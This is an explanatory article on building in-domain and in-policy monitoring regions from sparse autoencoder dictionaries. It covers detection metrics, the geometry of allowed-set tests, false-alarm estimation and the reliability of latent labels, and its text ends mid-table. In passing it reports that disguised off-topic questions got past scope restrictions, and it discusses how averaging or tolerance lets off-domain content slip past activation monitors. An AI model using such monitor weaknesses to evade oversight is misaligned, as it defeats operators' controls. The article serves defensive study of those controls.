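# Sparse autoencoder dictionaries as a basis for in-domain and in-policy regions of language model activation space

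## What is an in-domain or in-policy region?

Companies that deploy a large language model usually want it to do one job under one set of rules. The job is the model's *domain* and the rules are its *policy*. An in-domain region is a set of the model's internal states associated with doing the job, and an in-policy region is a set associated with responses the rules permit. Researchers have tried to define such regions with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small extra network that represents the model's internal state as a short list of active components, many of which people can name.

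A customer asks an airline's support assistant how to deduct a work trip from income tax, and it answers. Even if the answer is correct, the exchange is out of domain because the airline never meant to offer tax advice. Another customer asks for a refund on a ticket that the airline's rules make non-refundable, and the assistant grants the refund. That reply is in domain, because refunds are part of an airline's business, but out of policy.

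Both kinds of failure happen. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, gave language models instructions that confined them to one of 21 narrow roles and then asked them unrelated exam questions. Llama-3.3 70B refused about 70% of the questions in English, and only about 4% once the testers had disguised the same questions as requests within the role. Qwen-3 235B fell from 99% to 29%. As for policy, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns a website chatbot that told a bereaved customer to apply for a reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline's own web page excluded applications after travel. The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay $812.02. (Air Canada never explained what sort of software the chatbot was, so it may not have been a language model.)

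One can keep a model in domain and within policy at the level of text, with stricter instructions or a second model as judge. The alternative is to look at what the model computes while producing its answer.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the *activation*. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer reads from and adds to one running vector per token, called the *residual stream*. In Pythia-70M, a very small open model, that vector has 512 entries, so an activation is a point in a 512-dimensional space. A region is part of that space.

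Reading such a vector one entry, or neuron, at a time mostly fails, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A *feature* here is a property that the model itself represents, such as "this message is about a refund". *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) notes that there is little reason to expect features in the residual stream to line up with single entries. The working assumption is that each feature has a *direction* in the space, and that the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

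*Superposition* is the leading explanation of why single neurons are so hard to interpret. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a model may need to represent far more features than that. It can do so by letting the directions overlap, which causes some interference between features.

Superposition can be illustrated with three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87). If only A is present, at strength 1, a reading along A gives 1 and readings along B and C give −0.5. Discarding the negative readings correctly leaves only A. If A and B are both present at strength 1, each reads 0.5, half its true strength. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. The first entry of the vector changes with all three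 features, so someone who studies that entry alone will see it respond to unrelated things.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Researchers train an SAE on a large sample of activations in the hope of undoing superposition. Shu, Wu and colleagues' *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the general form, which in slightly different notation is:

```
z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)        encoder
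x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec           decoder
L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁          training loss
```

Here x is the activation, with d entries, and z is a longer vector with m entries, most of them zero. Each entry of z is a *latent*. Each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec, and the m directions together are the *dictionary*. The decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each active latent's direction by the latent's value, summing the results and adding a constant. The first term of the loss penalises *reconstruction error*, the part of x that the decoder fails to rebuild. The second sums the latents' absolute values, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of every direction, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the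 directions to compensate.

The function σ decides which latents are active:

- ReLU keeps every latent whose encoder output is above zero.
- TopK keeps the k latents with the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, and passes the output unchanged above it and as zero below it.

A TopK dictionary usually produces k active latents for any token, even one far outside the domain. Under the other two rules, the number of active latents varies, so it can help indicate whether a token is in the domain.

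Much of the literature calls latents "features", although a latent may not match any feature inside the model. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the two. They posit unknown features inside the model and hope that training finds, for each one, a latent with nearly the same direction. The loss rewards only sparsity and accurate reconstruction, not meaning. Cunningham and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work in which a sparsity penalty recovers the features that generated the data, but the theory assumes that the data are sparse sums of fixed directions, and researchers dispute whether that holds for language models.

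### A region as a membership test

A region has a test for whether a given activation belongs to it. The usual test computes a score s(x) for the activation x and counts x as inside the region if s(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a threshold. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the function s.

Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, rescale the activation space and then measure distance from the centre of a sample of rule-abiding activations. They hypothesise that once the model has been given a policy, violations occupy a distinct part of the space. Their method does not use an SAE. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, use SAEs to score a sequence of activations by how usual it is, in the domain, for the latents active at one layer to follow those active at the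 layer before. Given an SAE dictionary, one could also simply list the latents that may be active, the *allowed set*, and count any other active latent against membership.

People want such a test to detect, explain, or prevent departures from the domain or policy, and a test that serves one purpose may be useless for another.

Detection needs only a score that tends to be higher outside the region, so any correlate of being outside will do. If off-topic messages happen to be longer, a score that tracks length will work, except on short off-topic messages.

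A detector's alarm can be explained only if its score splits into parts that a person can check, such as the contribution from latents for income tax. This is the main reason to use a dictionary. Shaheen and Mendelson object that earlier detectors show little about why an input counts as out of scope, and they look up the latents behind their own scores in Neuronpedia, a public collection of labelled latents.

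Prevention has the strictest requirements. The operator changes the activation while the model runs, for example by zeroing every latent outside the allowed set, hoping to get a competent reply that stays within bounds. This works only if those latents help cause the unwanted behaviour and what remains of the activation is enough for the task. Rachmil and colleagues state that their method detects violations but does not prevent them.

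### Why a policy is harder to draw than a domain

Whether a message belongs to a domain is mostly a property of its text. Someone with a one-line description of the assistant's job could sort the tax question from the baggage question. Some cases are borderline. Shaheen and Mendelson trained a detector on business news, and the science-and-technology stories it most confidently accepted as in-domain were largely reports of technology companies' earnings, which could reasonably count as business news.

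A policy is a relation between rules, circumstances and a response. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, print a complete policy for an invented airline. Suppose that a customer has asked to cancel and confirmed it, and that the assistant replies: "I have cancelled your trip, and the refund will reach your card in 5 to 7 business days." Under that policy the verdict on this one sentence depends on the booking:

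| Booking | Reason for cancelling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Economy, uninsured, booked three days ago | Change of plan | Violation |
| Economy, uninsured, booked five hours ago | Change of plan | Compliant |
| Economy, insured, booked three days ago | Illness | Compliant |
| Economy, uninsured, booked three days ago | Airline cancelled the flight | Compliant |
| Business, booked three days ago | Change of plan | Compliant |
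| Business, first leg already flown | Change of plan | Violation |

All six replies are in domain, and their wording is identical. Whether a reply follows the policy can also depend on the order of events. The policy lets the agent offer some customers a certificate worth $100 per passenger after a cancelled flight, but only if the customer complains and explicitly asks for compensation. Making the same offer before the customer has done both breaks the policy. If the airline later changes its policy, some replies that complied with the old version will violate the new one.

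The activations in an in-policy region must already reflect the rules and the facts of the case, so the region cannot be a fixed set of activations associated with good-looking replies. This is why Rachmil and colleagues condition the model on the policy before they measure anything. But if the fare class is in a database and the assistant never looks it up, neither its context nor a test on its activations can determine whether a refund is allowed. Some rules need no region because software can enforce them, so a monitor is needed only for rules left to the agent. In Yao and colleagues' airline example, the booking software itself can reject a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but it leaves the baggage allowance to the agent.

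Papers use "domain" and "policy" differently. Lei and colleagues use "policies" for the boundary between allowed and disallowed queries, which is a domain in the sense used here. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) treats a domain as an agent's whole environment, including its tools and database, and a policy as the rules for behaving in it.

### Out-of-distribution detection and how to score it

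The machine learning precursor to both problems is *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*, which means deciding whether an input comes from the same source as a reference sample. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats it as a yes-or-no classification and distinguishes two ways an input can differ. In *covariate shift*, the inputs look different, as when a customer writes about baggage in slang. In *semantic shift*, the link between an input and its correct label changes, which in practice means the input is about something else. An airline wants to flag a question about taxes but accept the baggage question in slang, so a detector that reacts to any kind of novelty is a poor filter.

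The framing is attractive because nobody has to list everything that might go wrong. Shaheen and Mendelson fit their detector to in-domain text alone. Rachmil and colleagues model only compliant examples, but then choose the layer and threshold using a small labelled set that includes violations.

The results often report two measures of how well a score detects outside examples. *AUROC* is the probability that a random outside example scores higher than a random inside one; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. *FPR95* is the share of inside examples wrongly flagged as outside when the threshold flags 95% of the outside ones.

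Suppose ten airline messages have scores of 1, 2, 3, ..., 10. Of twenty off-topic messages, eighteen score above 10, one scores 6.5 and one scores 3.5. There are 200 pairs of one off-topic and one airline message. The off-topic message scores higher in all 180 pairs that include one of the eighteen high scorers, in six of the pairs that include the message at 6.5 and in three of the pairs that include the message at 3.5, so the AUROC is 189/200, or 0.945. To catch 95% of the off-topic messages, which is nineteen of the twenty, the threshold has to drop to 6.5. The airline messages at 7, 8, 9 and 10 are then false alarms, so FPR95 is 40%.

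A gate with a high AUROC, such as 0.945, can still turn away four customers in ten, which makes it unusable. The same problem occurs in real data. Shaheen and Mendelson report an AUROC of 0.92 but an FPR95 of 62% for the small open model Gemma-2 2B, with newsgroup posts as the domain and film reviews as the out-of-domain text.

### What a coherent basis would need

An SAE dictionary is not strictly a basis. A basis gives every vector exactly one set of coordinates, but a dictionary with more directions than the space has dimensions can represent the same activation in infinitely many ways, and the encoder produces one of them. Calling a dictionary a coherent basis for a region is therefore a claim about how good the encoder's representation is, and it holds only if three conditions are met.

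1. Each latent means one thing. If a latent responds to refunds and also to Norse mythology, an allowed set that includes it lets the mythology in, and an explanation that mentions it misleads. Latents do better than neurons on this score, though unevenly.
2. The dictionary covers the domain. Whatever the job requires has to show up in the latents and not in the reconstruction error, and in fine enough detail. Shaheen and Mendelson's detector did badly with Gemma-2 2B on CLINC150, a set of requests sorted into 150 narrow intents, and they blame latents too coarse to tell the intents apart. That is plausible, but they tried only one dictionary size, about 16,000 latents per layer, so it remains a conjecture.
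3. The boundary does not depend on an arbitrary choice of dictionary. Somebody picks m, λ, the function σ, the training text and the random starting point. If two equally good dictionaries disagree about whether an activation belongs, the region belongs to the dictionary more than to the model.

An alarm can work without the first and the third, as long as its score separates the messages that actually arrive. An explanation needs the first, and it is much less useful without the third, since using another dictionary might have led to a different explanation for the same alarm. Prevention depends most on coverage, because if the operator replaces the activation with what the allowed latents can rebuild, the model loses everything the dictionary missed.

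## How is a sparse dictionary turned into a region?

A region can use either half of an SAE. The decoder gives latent i a direction u_i, and the encoder gives it weights w_i and a bias b_i, which determine when it is active. Write z_i(x) for the value of latent i on the activation x, and A for the allowed set. There are five main ways to test whether x belongs:

```
span           x = b_dec + Σ_{i in A} a_i u_i        for some numbers a_i
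allowed set    z_j(x) = 0                            for every j not in A
tolerance      (number of j not in A with z_j(x) > 0) ≤ τ
distance       Σ_i (z_i(x) − μ_i)² / σ_i² ≤ τ        μ_i, σ_i from an in-domain sample
transitions    average of −log p(j | i) ≤ τ          i active at one layer, j at the next
```

The span test depends on the decoder, and the other four tests depend on the encoder. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) observes that earlier work usually identifies a latent with its decoder direction alone, although that direction is only what the latent writes into the residual stream. The encoder weights can point in a different direction, so defining a region requires choosing a test as well as a list of allowed latents.

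### The span of the allowed directions

The span contains every weighted sum of the allowed directions. It is not a sensible region for an SAE dictionary, because disallowed directions can also lie in the span. It would be sensible for a true basis, in which no vector lies in the span of the others.

Gemma-2 2B's activations have 2,304 entries. By linear algebra, every possible activation, whether it comes from a baggage query or a question about Norse mythology, is therefore a weighted sum of any 2,304 linearly independent directions. The dictionaries that Shaheen and Mendelson used have about 16,000 latents per layer, so a region that allows one latent in seven could allow every possible activation. A broad domain might well need that many, since the allowed set also has to cover grammar, punctuation and other content of ordinary messages.

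The number of allowed latents is only a rough guide to the dimension of their span. According to *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the standard training objective favours learning more directions within a feature's subspace than are needed to span it. So 3,000 allowed latents might span far fewer than 2,304 dimensions, and it is better to compute the rank of the matrix of their directions than to count the latents.

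A smaller span has a different problem. The SAE leaves some reconstruction error, so hardly any activation lies exactly inside the span, and the test has to accept activations that are close to it. If the span is large, such a test would exclude little. In a d-dimensional activation space, a random vector has on average k/d of its squared length inside a k-dimensional span, so when d is 2,304, a span of 1,152 dimensions captures half of it. Real activations are not random, so this is only a rough guide.

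The span also includes negative amounts of each direction, which the SAE never produces. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) points out that an SAE's reconstructions lie in a sparse non-negative span, where every latent is zero or positive and few are positive at once. Excluding negative amounts does little by itself to narrow the region, since 2,305 suitably placed directions can fill a 2,304-dimensional space using only non-negative amounts. The encoder narrows the region more by letting only a few latents be active at a time.

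The span of a few latents can still work as a region for a single concept. Bhalla and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, activations for concepts such as age, temperature or the day of the week lie along smooth curves or surfaces. They consider a curve or surface captured if a small, fixed group of latents can reconstruct every point on it to within an error ε. A span of two or three directions excludes nearly all other activations, but a domain contains a great many concepts, so its span would need many more directions.

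### The allowed set as an intersection of half-spaces

The allowed-set test runs the encoder and checks that every forbidden latent is inactive. With a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, latent j is inactive exactly when w_j·x + b_j ≤ θ_j, where θ_j is its threshold. A flat boundary therefore separates the half-space where the latent is active from the half-space where it is inactive. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proves this for single latents.

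The region for an allowed set follows in one step. An activation belongs if it is on the silent side of every forbidden latent's boundary:

```
R_A = { x : w_j·x + b_j ≤ θ_j  for every j not in A }        (θ_j = 0 for ReLU)
```

This region is an intersection of half-spaces, one per forbidden latent, so it is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside. For any x and y in the region and any t between 0 and 1, the encoder's output for latent j on the mixture tx + (1 − t)y is the same weighted average of its outputs on x and y. Both of those outputs are at most θ_j, so their average is too.

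The three directions from the superposition example show how this differs from the span. They are A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Let the encoder weights equal the directions, with no biases, and allow A and B but forbid C. The three directions sum to zero, so C = −A − B, and the forbidden direction lies in the span of the two allowed ones. The half-space test excludes it:

| Activation | In the span of A and B? | Non-negative sum of A and B? | Encoder output for C | In the allowed-set region? |
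|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | Yes | Yes | −0.5 | Yes |
| A + B = (0.5, 0.87) | Yes | Yes | −1 | Yes |
| C = (−0.5, −0.87) | Yes | No | 1 | No |
| −A = (−1, 0) | Yes | No | 0.5 | No |
| (0.9, −0.4) | Yes | No | −0.1 | Yes |

The allowed-set test can accept activations that the SAE reconstructs poorly. In the last row, only latent A fires, at 0.9, so the SAE reconstructs the activation as (0.9, 0), with an error of 0.4. The test still accepts the activation because latent C doesn't fire. In a real dictionary, an activation unlike anything in the SAE's training data might fire no forbidden latent, or no latent at all, and so pass. A cap on reconstruction error would reject many of these activations.

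Convexity also restricts the shapes that a region can take. If the activations for the seven days of the week lie around a circle, a convex region that includes all seven must include the middle of the circle too, even if the middle represents no day. Hindupur and colleagues make the same point about single latents: a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary works well only for concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. (The Safety Polytope, a method for policies, also uses an intersection of half-spaces but learns them from labelled examples.)

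### Why TopK is different

A TopK encoder has no fixed boundary for each latent, because whether one fires depends on what the others are doing.

Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, divide the space into cells, one for each possible set of active latents. For a TopK encoder, the cell for a set S contains the activations on which every latent in S has a larger output than every latent outside it:

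```
w_i·x + b_i > w_j·x + b_j        for every i in S and every j not in S
```

Each cell is an intersection of half-spaces, so it is convex. The allowed-set region is the union of the cells whose K active latents are all allowed, and this union need not be convex. ReLU and JumpReLU regions are also unions of cells, but they don't need the inequalities for the allowed latents, because those latents can be either on or off.

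The planar example is enough to show the failure. Keep the same encoder but set K = 1, so that only the largest output survives:

| Activation | Output for A | Output for B | Output for C | Active latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1.0 | −1.4 | 0.4 | A |
| (−2, 0.5) | −2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | B |
| Midpoint (−0.5, −0.25) | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | C |

The first two activations belong to the region, but their midpoint does not. C is inactive at (−2, 0.5), even though its output is higher there than at the midpoint, because B's output is higher still. An off-domain signal of a given strength can therefore go undetected at any token where K allowed latents are stronger.

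Budd and colleagues also describe the TopK cells geometrically. They treat each latent's encoder weights as a centre and measure the squared distance from x to that centre, minus an adjustment that depends on the latent's bias and the length of its weight vector. The K latents with the largest outputs have the centres nearest to x by this measure. An allowed-set region for a TopK dictionary is thus the set of activations whose K nearest centres all belong to allowed latents.

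### False alarms and tolerance

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 1,000 forbidden latents each fire by chance on 1 in 100,000 in-domain tokens, independently of one another. A single in-domain token then fails the allowed-set test about 1% of the time, which sounds tolerable. But a text of 500 tokens gives the 1,000 latents 500,000 chances to fire. It has five false firings on average, and the probability of none is

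```
(1 − 0.00001)^500,000 ≈ e^−5 ≈ 0.007
```

About 99% of in-domain texts would activate at least one forbidden latent. Reducing that share to 1% would require each forbidden latent to activate on no more than about 1 in 50 million in-domain tokens.

The figure is too pessimistic because real firings are not independent. One odd phrase may activate several related latents over several tokens. If false firings came in clusters of ten, a text would contain half a cluster on average, and about 39% of texts would raise an alarm, which is still far too many for a customer-service gate.

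One remedy is to tolerate a few latents that never fired in a trusted sample. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, count how many such latents fire on a test example and use the count as its anomaly score. This can work even with their TopK dictionaries, which fix the total number of active latents, because the number of unfamiliar ones can still vary. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports a similar signal, in which more latents fire on inputs unlike the reference data.

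If firings are independent and occur at the rates above, a limit of 11 would wrongly reject about 0.5% of 500-token texts. The limit has to grow with the length of the text, because a 2,000-token text would average 20 false firings and nearly always exceed 11.

Tolerance also reduces detection. Suppose a customer adds a one-line tax question to a 500-token complaint about baggage, and the question activates six forbidden latents. The total stays within the limit of 11 if the rest of the text activates five or fewer, which happens about 60% of the time. The count weights a latent for income tax the same as one that fires at random.

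Replacing z_j(x) = 0 with z_j(x) ≤ t_j, for some small t_j, instead allows weak firings. With a ReLU dictionary, this only shifts each boundary outwards, and the region stays convex. Limiting the number of forbidden latents that may fire generally makes the region non-convex. For example, with two forbidden latents and a limit of one, the region is everything except where both are active.

### Estimating what the sample missed

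The simplest way to choose the allowed set is to collect a sample of in-domain texts, allow every latent that fires on it and forbid the rest. The false-alarm rate then depends on how often new in-domain texts activate latents that never fired on the sample. Good-Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, addresses this kind of problem. It was developed for species missing from a sample, but it also applies to latents.

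Let T be the number of texts in the sample and Q₁ the number of latents that fired in exactly one of them. The estimated number of unseen latents that will fire in the next text is Q₁/T.

A latent that fires in a share p of texts has probability p(1 − p)^T of not firing in the first T texts and then firing in the next one. It is T + 1 times as likely to fire in exactly one of T + 1 texts, because that text could be any of them. Summing over all latents shows that the expected number that fire for the first time in the next text equals the expected number that fire in exactly one of T + 1 texts, divided by T + 1. Q₁/T is very close to this value. The latents need not be independent, but the texts must be random draws from the same source.

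The 1,000 rare latents from the false-alarm calculation each fire in about 0.5% of 500-token texts. Here is what a designer who starts with none of them allowed could expect:

| Sample size | Rare latents that fired in exactly one text | Estimated newcomers in the next text | In-domain texts that fail a strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 texts | About 370 | 1.8 | About 84% |
| 1,000 texts | About 34 | 0.03 | About 3% |

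A larger sample nearly eliminates false alarms by moving almost all of the 1,000 latents into the allowed set. If one of those latents represents income tax and a single customer in the sample mentioned income tax, the gate accepts tax questions. Good-Turing estimation measures the false alarms but not these wrong acceptances. It also fails if the source changes, for example when an airline's customers ask about snow in winter but the sample was collected in summer.

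Gaps in the sample can be arbitrary. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs often *tile* a continuous concept, with different latents covering different parts of it. If a dictionary has one latent for each day of the week and nobody in the sample mentioned a Sunday flight, the allowed set will be missing the Sunday latent.

*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) needed much less data to find latents that mark a particular language. It kept the latents that fired in every sentence of a sample and removed those that also fired consistently on random strings of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B the selection stabilized by about 100 sentences, usually with fewer than five latents per language. A small sample is enough to find latents that fire in every sentence, but an allowed set must include rare latents too, which a small sample can miss. It also needs the latents that *LangFIR* removed, many of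 which respond to things like punctuation and white space, because a set of only distinctive latents would reject practically every sentence.

### Distances and densities

Counting ignores which latents fire together and how strongly each one fires, but a distance can account for strength. Johnston and colleagues compute the mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i of each latent in the trusted sample, then sum an activation's squared deviations from these means, each divided by σ_i². The sum is a squared Mahalanobis distance that treats the latents as uncorrelated. A latent that never fired in the sample has σ_i = 0, so the formula needs a minimum σ_i, which largely determines how much such a latent adds to the sum when it fires.

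Johnston and colleagues compared the distance with the plain count by using each to detect faulty answers from a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They had trained the model to answer correctly when a prompt contained one kind of name and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. The count had a mean AUROC of 0.737 and the distance 0.729, so including strengths did not improve detection in that experiment. The result might differ for domains, because the experiment tested for a way of answering rather than a subject.

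Distance from a mean also suits sparse values badly. Imagine two latents, one for baggage and one for refunds. Half of the in-domain tokens have values (4, 0) and the other half (0, 4). The mean is (2, 2), which no token has, and both standard deviations are 2:

| Values | Occurs in the domain? | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | Yes | 2 |
| (0, 4) | Yes | 2 |
| (0, 0) | No | 2 |
| (4, 4) | No | 2 |
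| (2, 2) | No | 0 |

The score is best for a pattern that never occurs, and it does not distinguish one latent firing alone from both firing together. *At the Edge of Understanding* also uses a mean of this kind. Its fine-tuning pulls the latents of unusual inputs towards that mean.

To do better, a density has to represent which latents occur together. Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model, which physicists devised for interacting on-off units, to the pattern of active latents. In its usual form, with s_i = 1 if latent i is active and 0 otherwise, it is

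```
log p(s) = Σ_i h_i s_i + Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + constant
```

Two latents are more likely to fire together if their coupling J_ij is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Bhalla and colleagues use the couplings to find groups of latents that jointly represent one concept, but −log p(s) could also serve as a membership score. It would separate all the cases in the table except (2, 2), which is identical to (4, 4) when the strengths are discarded. The couplings are hard to estimate in practice because a dictionary of 16,000 latents has about 128 million of them.

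### Transitions between layers

Every test so far uses a single layer. Shaheen and Mendelson's layer-to-layer score can place a text outside the region even if each of its latents is familiar.

At each layer, the method averages every latent's value over the tokens of the text, discards latents that are common in text generally, and keeps the ten with the highest averages. One version then records every latent that appears in the top ten for the in-domain texts, which gives an allowed set for each layer. A new text is scored by how many of its latents are in these sets. Other versions record pairs of latents from adjacent layers, or triples from three consecutive layers.

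Their main version replaces the record with probabilities. Let C(i, j) be the number of in-domain texts in which latent i is among the ten at one layer and latent j among the ten at the next. Let N(i) be the sum of C(i, j) over all j, D the size of the dictionary and α a small constant. Then

```
p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)
```

The score averages −log p(j | i) over the 100 pairs between adjacent layers and then over the layers. Adding the constant α (Laplace smoothing) gives any pair absent from the sample a small probability, because a probability of zero would make the score infinite.

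For example, with α = 1 and D = 16,000, a latent i that was among the ten in 500 texts has N(i) = 5,000. A pair that occurred in 400 of those texts contributes about 4.0 to the average, and a pair that never occurred contributes about 10.0. If latent i never appeared in the sample, every pair starting from it contributes about 9.7. An entirely unfamiliar latent therefore counts as slightly less anomalous than a pairing of familiar ones that never occurred. This is an odd property for a domain gate, but it follows from the formula, since more data about latent i makes the absence of a pair more surprising.

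### What pooling over tokens discards

An SAE encodes one token at a time, but a gate usually has to classify a whole message, so most of these tests have to combine latents across tokens. Shaheen and Mendelson average them. They also tried using only the last token, whose activation can reflect everything before it, but found the average more stable.

Averaging dilutes brief signals. Suppose a refund latent fires at 1 on 50 of 500 tokens and a tax latent fires at 20 on just two. Their averages are 0.1 and 0.08. If ten latents behave like the refund latent, the tax latent drops out of the top ten and doesn't affect the score. Wong and colleagues also average over tokens, but they count any latent whose average is above zero, even if it fires only once. This brings back the false alarms of the strict allowed set, and the problem gets worse as texts get longer. Taking each latent's maximum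 over the tokens and keeping the latents with the largest maxima would preserve short, strong signals, but would also let one stray spike dominate.

Averaging the activations before encoding them can make the encoding miss an off-domain token completely. In the planar example, three tokens at A and one at C average to about (0.63, −0.22), where latent C is inactive. Encoding each token first and then averaging gives latent C a value of 0.25.

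Taking the average or maximum of each latent's activations across tokens discards the order of the tokens and which latents fired on the same one. This may not matter much for topic detection, but a policy can depend on the lost information, as the airline's rule on compensation certificates does. The same latents could fire whether the offer comes before or after the request. The pooled values would then distinguish the two conversations only if some latent represented what had already happened.

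## How interpretable are the learned features?

A region built from latents is only as meaningful as the latents themselves. Suppose an airline forbids a latent labeled "income tax". If the latent also fires on baggage forms, or misses some tax questions, the gate will misjudge those messages however carefully the airline chose its test.

### Labelling latents and testing the labels

A dictionary has too many latents for people to describe by hand, so researchers have a language model label them. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure for neurons in 2023, and Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, describe it as the standard method for SAEs too:

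1. Run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, and collect passages on which the latent fires, mostly those on which it fires hardest.
2. Show these passages to a language model, which writes a short label.
3. Give a language model the label and some new passages, and have it predict the latent's activation on them. The better the predictions, the higher the label's score.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of the last step. In *simulation*, the language model predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. In *detection*, the model picks out the passages in which the latent fires anywhere. In *fuzzing*, it is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the latent fires on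 those tokens. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so the paper mainly reports fuzzing scores, which correlate with simulation scores.

Cunningham and colleagues used automatic labelling in 2023. The same year, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published similar work on a one-layer transformer, and in 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists DNA sequences and legal terminology among the things that the 2023 latents picked out. These examples show that some latents have recognisable meanings. Drawing a boundary requires knowing how closely each latent keeps to its meaning, which is hard to judge from a label score.

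Korznikov and colleagues test each label on 100 passages, 50 that activate the latent and 50 random ones that do not. A model uses the label to predict which passages activate the latent, and the score is the share of correct predictions. Suppose a label scores 0.9, with five mistakes in each half, and the latent fires on 1% of ordinary passages. At the same error rates, in 10,000 ordinary passages the model would predict activation for 90 of the 100 that activate the latent and 990 of the 9,900 that do not. The latent would then fire on only about 8% of the passages that seem to fit its label. The model may have misjudged some of the 990, but the score does not separate these from passages that fit the label but do not activate the latent.

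### Precision and sensitivity

*Precision* is the share of a latent's firings that are on its concept. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires. The two matter differently for forbidden and allowed latents:

| Fault | If the latent is forbidden | If the latent is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fires outside its concept | In-domain text raises a false alarm | Outside content can pass |
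| Fails to fire on its concept | Forbidden content can pass | Harmless, unless a latent outside the allowed set fires instead |

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports that most earlier work looked mainly at the passages that activate a latent most strongly, and that several of the more rigorous studies measured only precision. Looking at activating passages cannot reveal low sensitivity, because they exclude the passages the latent missed.

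To measure a latent's sensitivity, Tian and colleagues collected 15 short passages on which it fires and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new passages like them. Sensitivity is the share of the ten on which the latent fires. They didn't give GPT-4.1-mini the latent's label, because text generated from a bad label might fail to activate a latent that has nothing else wrong with it.

Tian and colleagues' main test used a dictionary of about a million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, taken from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU dictionaries. Most latents did well, but some with high label scores often failed to fire on new passages generated for the test. Of 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of these passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether the generated text was at fault, they had people blindly compare 62 passages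 that had failed to activate a latent with passages that did activate it. The annotators rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from activating ones, and gave genuine activating passages the same rating 83% of the time.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Sensitivity also fell with size in seven types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. At a given size, it was higher in dictionaries that let more latents fire at once. An operator who wants more specific latents, such as separate ones for income tax and airport tax, may therefore have to accept that they are less reliable.

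At an average sensitivity of 0.86, a forbidden latent misses about one in seven passages of the kind it normally catches. A tax question may well activate several tax latents, and if three of them missed independently, all three would miss together about 0.3% of the time. But Tian and colleagues scored latents one at a time, so we can't tell from their results how often several latents miss the same passage.

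These figures are probably too favourable for an operator who chooses latents by label. The generated passages resemble those that already activate the latent, so a latent labelled "tax" that fires only on American tax returns could have perfect sensitivity and still never fire on questions about VAT. In preliminary experiments, adding the automatic label to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the latent. Tian and colleagues attributed this to labels that were too general. They also excluded latents that fired on too few passages in two million tokens and latents that often stopped firing when the passage was cut short, which removed 79% of the million-latent dictionary. A strict allowed set forbids most of a dictionary, including many of the rare latents that the study leaves out.

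### Absorption

Some of the missing firings occur when two features form a hierarchy, meaning that one is present whenever the other is. For example, the feature "starts with S" is present whenever the word "short" appears. Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs learn to represent the general feature through the specific latent, so the general latent does not fire when the specific one does. They call this *feature absorption*.

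The sparsity penalty is what makes absorption pay. Let s be the model's direction for "starts with S" and h its direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On an S-word without a latent of its own the activation is s, and on "short" it is s + h. Two dictionaries can rebuild both activations exactly:

| Dictionary | Active on "short" | Penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | s at 1, h at 1 | 2 |
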